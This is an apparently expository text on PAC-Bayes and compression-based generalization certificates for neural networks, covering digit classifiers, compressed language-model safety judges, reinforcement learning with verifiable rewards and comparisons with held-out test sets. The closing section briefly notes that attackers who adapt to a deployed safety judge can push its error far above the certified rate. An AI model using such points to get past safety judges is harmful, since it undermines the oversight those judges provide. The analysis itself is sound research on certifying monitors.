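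That term can be very large. If the actual variance is twice the guess in every coordinate, the Gaussian formula gives 0.153 nats per coordinate, or 153,000 nats per step for a million parameters. Even a 1% error in the variance adds about 25 nats per step. The term disappears only if the observer can work out the noise from public or already visible information. Because the bound also contains population gradients, it helps explain which features of training matter but does not certify a trained network.

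### Gaussian posteriors for image classifiers

PAC-Bayes bounds can give such a certificate. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) was the first widely noticed success for networks with far more parameters than training examples. The networks were trained on 55,000 images to distinguish handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from digits from 5 to 9.

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network in the ordinary way, then placed a Gaussian around its weights and adjusted the centre and the width for each weight to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. For a network with one hidden layer and 471,000 parameters, the relative entropy was 5,144 nats and the randomized network's training error was 2.8%. The bound on its test error was 16.1%, and the measured test error was 3.4%. The VC dimension was in the millions, so a bound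 based on it would have been useless.

Replacing the labels with random ones raised the relative entropy to about 201,000 nats and made the bound vacuous, as it should be for a network that cannot beat chance on new images. The calculation therefore distinguished learning from memorization in the same architecture.

Much of the 5,144 nats came from the distance between the random initial weights and the trained ones. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced this distance in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021) by learning the prior's centre from part of the data. For the harder task of identifying all ten digits, they certified an error of at most about 1.5% for a convolutional network whose test error was about 1%.

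### Counting the bits of a compressed network

A Gaussian posterior gives a bound for a network with random weights, while compression gives one for a single fixed network. Quantization first rounds the trained parameters to a few allowed values, and a lossless compressor then turns them into a short file. The file's length in bits, multiplied by ln 2, replaces the relative entropy in the bound. The prior is either the Solomonoff prior or the prior defined by the code. For large models, researchers usually keep a public base model fixed and encode only the changes made by fine-tuning.

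In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this to safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. They fine-tuned five public judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In their most compact method, LoRA-GT, each layer can have a single trainable number, which scales a fixed pattern of changes to that layer's weights.

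For a judge with 32 layers, two bits per layer take 64 bits, and one shared 16-bit scale brings the file to 80 bits. The decoder also has to know where the file ends, so the code first states the length. For a file of 80 bits this takes

⌊log₂ 80⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ 80⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 = 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 bits.

The whole message has 91 bits, and the relative entropy is at most 91 ln 2 ≈ 63 nats.

Suppose that this judge errs on 15% of 792 training examples, the size of the smallest data set in the paper. Lamb and colleagues use a version of the kl bound whose confidence term is ln((2 + √(2n))/δ), or 6.7 nats for δ = 0.05. The bound requires

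kl(0.15‖p) ≤ (63.1 + 6.7)/792 = 0.088,

and the largest such p is 0.335. The certified error is therefore 33.5%. With 300,567 examples, the size of the largest data set, the same file and training error would give 15.8%. If every layer had its own 16-bit scale, the file would have 576 bits, and the certificate for 792 examples would rise from 33.5% to about 65%.

The confidence term is larger than necessary for a single fixed judge. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) proves a version in which this term is only ln(1/δ), which is 3.0 nats here and gives 32.9%.

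The published certificates also account for the random seed, the choice of settings and a flag that records whether the file was compressed. The table shows their results for the judge Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. LoRA is a standard fine-tuning method with many more trainable parameters.

| Data set | Training examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified error, LoRA-GT |
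|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 11.2% | 14.3% | 38.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0% | 13.4% | 25.9% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6% | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0% | 18.2% | 20.0% |

All the certificates for standard LoRA were vacuous because its files took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Across the five judges, file length predicted the certificate much better than base model size did. Rounding too coarsely can make the certificate worse, however. On average, two bits per number gave the best LoRA-GT certificates on the two small data sets, but four bits did better on the two large ones, where a shorter file helps little and the extra errors matter more.

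### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove generalization bounds for language models that learn from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The model samples its answers at random, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used in sampling as a separate input drawn in advance. The prompt, the random numbers and the parameters together then determine the answer, so the usual bound applies.

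Their bound on accuracy subtracts a penalty from the average accuracy on training prompts. With m prompts, k sampled answers per prompt and a file of C bits, the main penalty is

(1 + 1/√k) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / (2m) ).

For a 5,000-bit file, 450,000 prompts and 64 answers per prompt, the penalty is 7.0 percentage points at δ = 0.05. With 2.5 million prompts, it would be 2.9 points. Measuring training accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts adds a further 2.2 points.

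To get a short file without losing much accuracy, the method first trains a large set of changes to the base model Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning. The resulting model is then used as a teacher to train a student with far fewer trainable parameters, by scoring the student's own answers word by word. Finally, the student's parameters are rounded to five levels. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher can be arbitrarily complex.

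The experiments covered four domains, with about 456,000 prompts for mathematics, 505,000 for programming, 439,000 for general knowledge and 2.5 million for translating questions into database queries. The certified accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's measured accuracy and 6–11% below the student's. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy in files that were on average 14,796 times smaller. Training the compact model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average.

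### Coding the training process

Fine-tuning certificates take the base model as given. Certifying a language model trained from scratch requires encoding all of its parameters, and even at four bits each, the file grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead.

Their method also has a teacher and a student. At each step, the student generates candidate batches of text from its current distribution, using a random seed that the decoder shares. The teacher selects one candidate by a rule that makes the selected batch look like a draw from the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the file records only the candidate's number. The decoder can regenerate the batch and repeat the training step without the teacher.

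The number takes about D(Q_t‖P_t) bits, plus a small overhead, where Q_t is the teacher's distribution and P_t is the student's. When the two distributions are nearly the same, the number adds almost nothing to the file, even if the text is unpredictable. The length of the file therefore depends on how much the student learns from the teacher, not directly on the student's number of parameters.

For models trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, the code takes about one bit per parameter. That is ln 2/20 = 0.035 nats per token. The bound they use, from earlier work by Finzi and colleagues, adds

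C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

to the training loss, where C is the code length in nats per token, apart from a small confidence term, V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures the variation of the loss. With V = 50,257 and Σ left out, the addition is 0.64 nats per token for one bit per parameter and 2.03 nats for four bits. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats.

In their experiments, the bound was better than one based on a four-bit code, even when they assumed that rounding to four bits did not hurt the model. The bound also improved with model size, both when training used a fixed 2 billion tokens and when it used 20 tokens per parameter. The code length per parameter fell as a power of model size, so the certified gap would shrink to zero if this trend continued. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was best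 after about one pass and then got worse.

Producing the file would take impractically long, because the expected number of candidates grows exponentially with D(Q_t‖P_t). Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the code's length without writing the code, by training the student on samples drawn directly from the teacher. They show that the actual length would rarely differ much from the calculated one.

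### Charging for behavior and choosing prompts

Many files can describe models that behave identically. Eamaz and Soltanalian add up the prior probabilities of all implementations with the same loss on every input. If three implementations are equally likely and two of them behave alike, specifying the shared behavior takes ln 1.5 nats instead of ln 3, which is one bit less. They also enumerated all 19,683 3 × 3 matrices with weights of −1, 0 or 1, each with two levels of precision for the intermediate results. In their example, specifying an implementation takes 15.3 bits, while specifying its behavior takes 11.9 bits.

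Researchers can't check a full language model on every input. If they use the training data to find a group of similar implementations, they need fresh inputs to test whether the group behaves alike. If they test 1,000 fresh inputs and find no disagreement, this step adds 0.3 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence, so the grouping helps only if the saving in bits lowers the bound by more than that.

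Users of an existing language model may change only the instructions they give it, called the prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) treats each possible prompt as a hypothesis and uses another language model's probabilities as the prior. On a task of recognizing hate speech, a search for the smallest bound found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which has a negative log probability of 17.4 nats under the prior. With this prompt, the model misclassified 13.1% of 160 examples and 11.2% of the test set. The paper reports an upper bound of 46.8% on the error, at 90% confidence. For these numbers, the formula it cites gives about 61%, while the kl bound gives 37%.

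### Comparison with a held-out test set

The hospital can certify a network much more simply with a held-out test set. Since the network does not depend on the test records, the hospital can treat it as fixed in advance and give it a prior probability of 1. The relative entropy is then ln(1/1) = 0, and only the confidence term is left. The hospital does not need to compress the network or add noise to it.

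For the judge with 792 examples, if we held out 79 of them and found an error rate of 15%, we could certify an error of at most about 26%, compared with 33.5% for the 80-bit file. Lamb and colleagues made this comparison on their data and found that certificates from held-out examples became tighter than PAC-Bayes certificates once they held out about 10% of the two small data sets, or 1% of Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within three percentage points of each other.

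The case for a test set is even stronger in the reinforcement-learning experiments. Holding out 4,096 prompts, less than 1% of each data set, would give a certificate within 1.9 percentage points of the measured accuracy at 95% confidence. A test set would also work for the more accurate teacher, which the compression bound does not cover.

PAC-Bayes certificates let the hospital train on all its records, which matters most when labels are scarce. They also need no correction for comparing many hypotheses, but that correction is small for a test set. By the union bound, choosing among 100 networks on the same test set adds only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats to the confidence term.

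The other advantage is the link to complexity, which a test score lacks. Lamb and colleagues object that a test set gives the same guarantee to a thousand-bit file and a million-bit file if their test errors are equal. That is correct for certification, because the guarantee concerns only the error. Their own results also show that a better certificate does not always mean a better judge. Standard LoRA had the lower test error on all four data sets in the table, but only LoRA-GT had useful certificates.

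Learned priors combine the two approaches. In the digit-recognition experiment, the prior is already a good network, and the images used for the bound serve largely as its test set. A fixed network with a 1% error rate on 30,000 held-out images, half the usual training set, would have a certificate of about 1.2%, slightly lower than the 1.5% above.

### Certified models and deployed models

The certificates often apply to a different model from the one people would prefer to use. Dziugaite and Roy certified a randomized network with a test error of 3.4%, although the original network's was 1.8%. Zhu et al. and Qiu et al. certified the student rather than the teacher.

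Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, transfer a certificate from a simple surrogate to the original model. The original can be wrong only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of original ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels. Suppose that the standard LoRA judge for BeaverTails disagrees with its LoRA-GT counterpart on 5% of 10,000 new answers. The true rate of disagreement is then at most 5.6% with 95% confidence. Adding this to the 20.0% certified for the LoRA-GT judge gives a bound of 25.6% on the standard judge's error, with 90% confidence overall, compared with a test error of 14.0%. The original model's bound can never be smaller than its surrogate's, but the method applies to any architecture and leaves the original unchanged. Bazinet and colleagues tested it on image classifiers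 and on the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2.

Certificates that start from a public base model also require that the base model did not depend on the training examples, since it is part of the prior. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their data sets were used to train the base judges, but this does not rule it out. The prompts used by Zhu and colleagues include well-known public benchmarks, which may also have been in the base model's training data. The examples must also be independent, and several answers to the same prompt generally are not.

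Finally, every certificate assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. For a safety judge, that distribution depends on the model that writes the answers, its settings and system prompt, and the people who use it. The distribution can include hostile prompts, and Egida consists entirely of attempts to get around safety training. But attackers who study the deployed judge and adapt to its mistakes create a new distribution, where the judge's error rate could be far above the certified one. The error rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, and the training data do not bound that distance.

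Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a new distribution when labelled examples from it are available. If the model was chosen without those examples, the complexity term disappears, leaving the ordinary bound for a held-out test set. Lamb and colleagues recommend recomputing the judges' certificate after any change of distribution, which takes one pass over a newly labelled sample.
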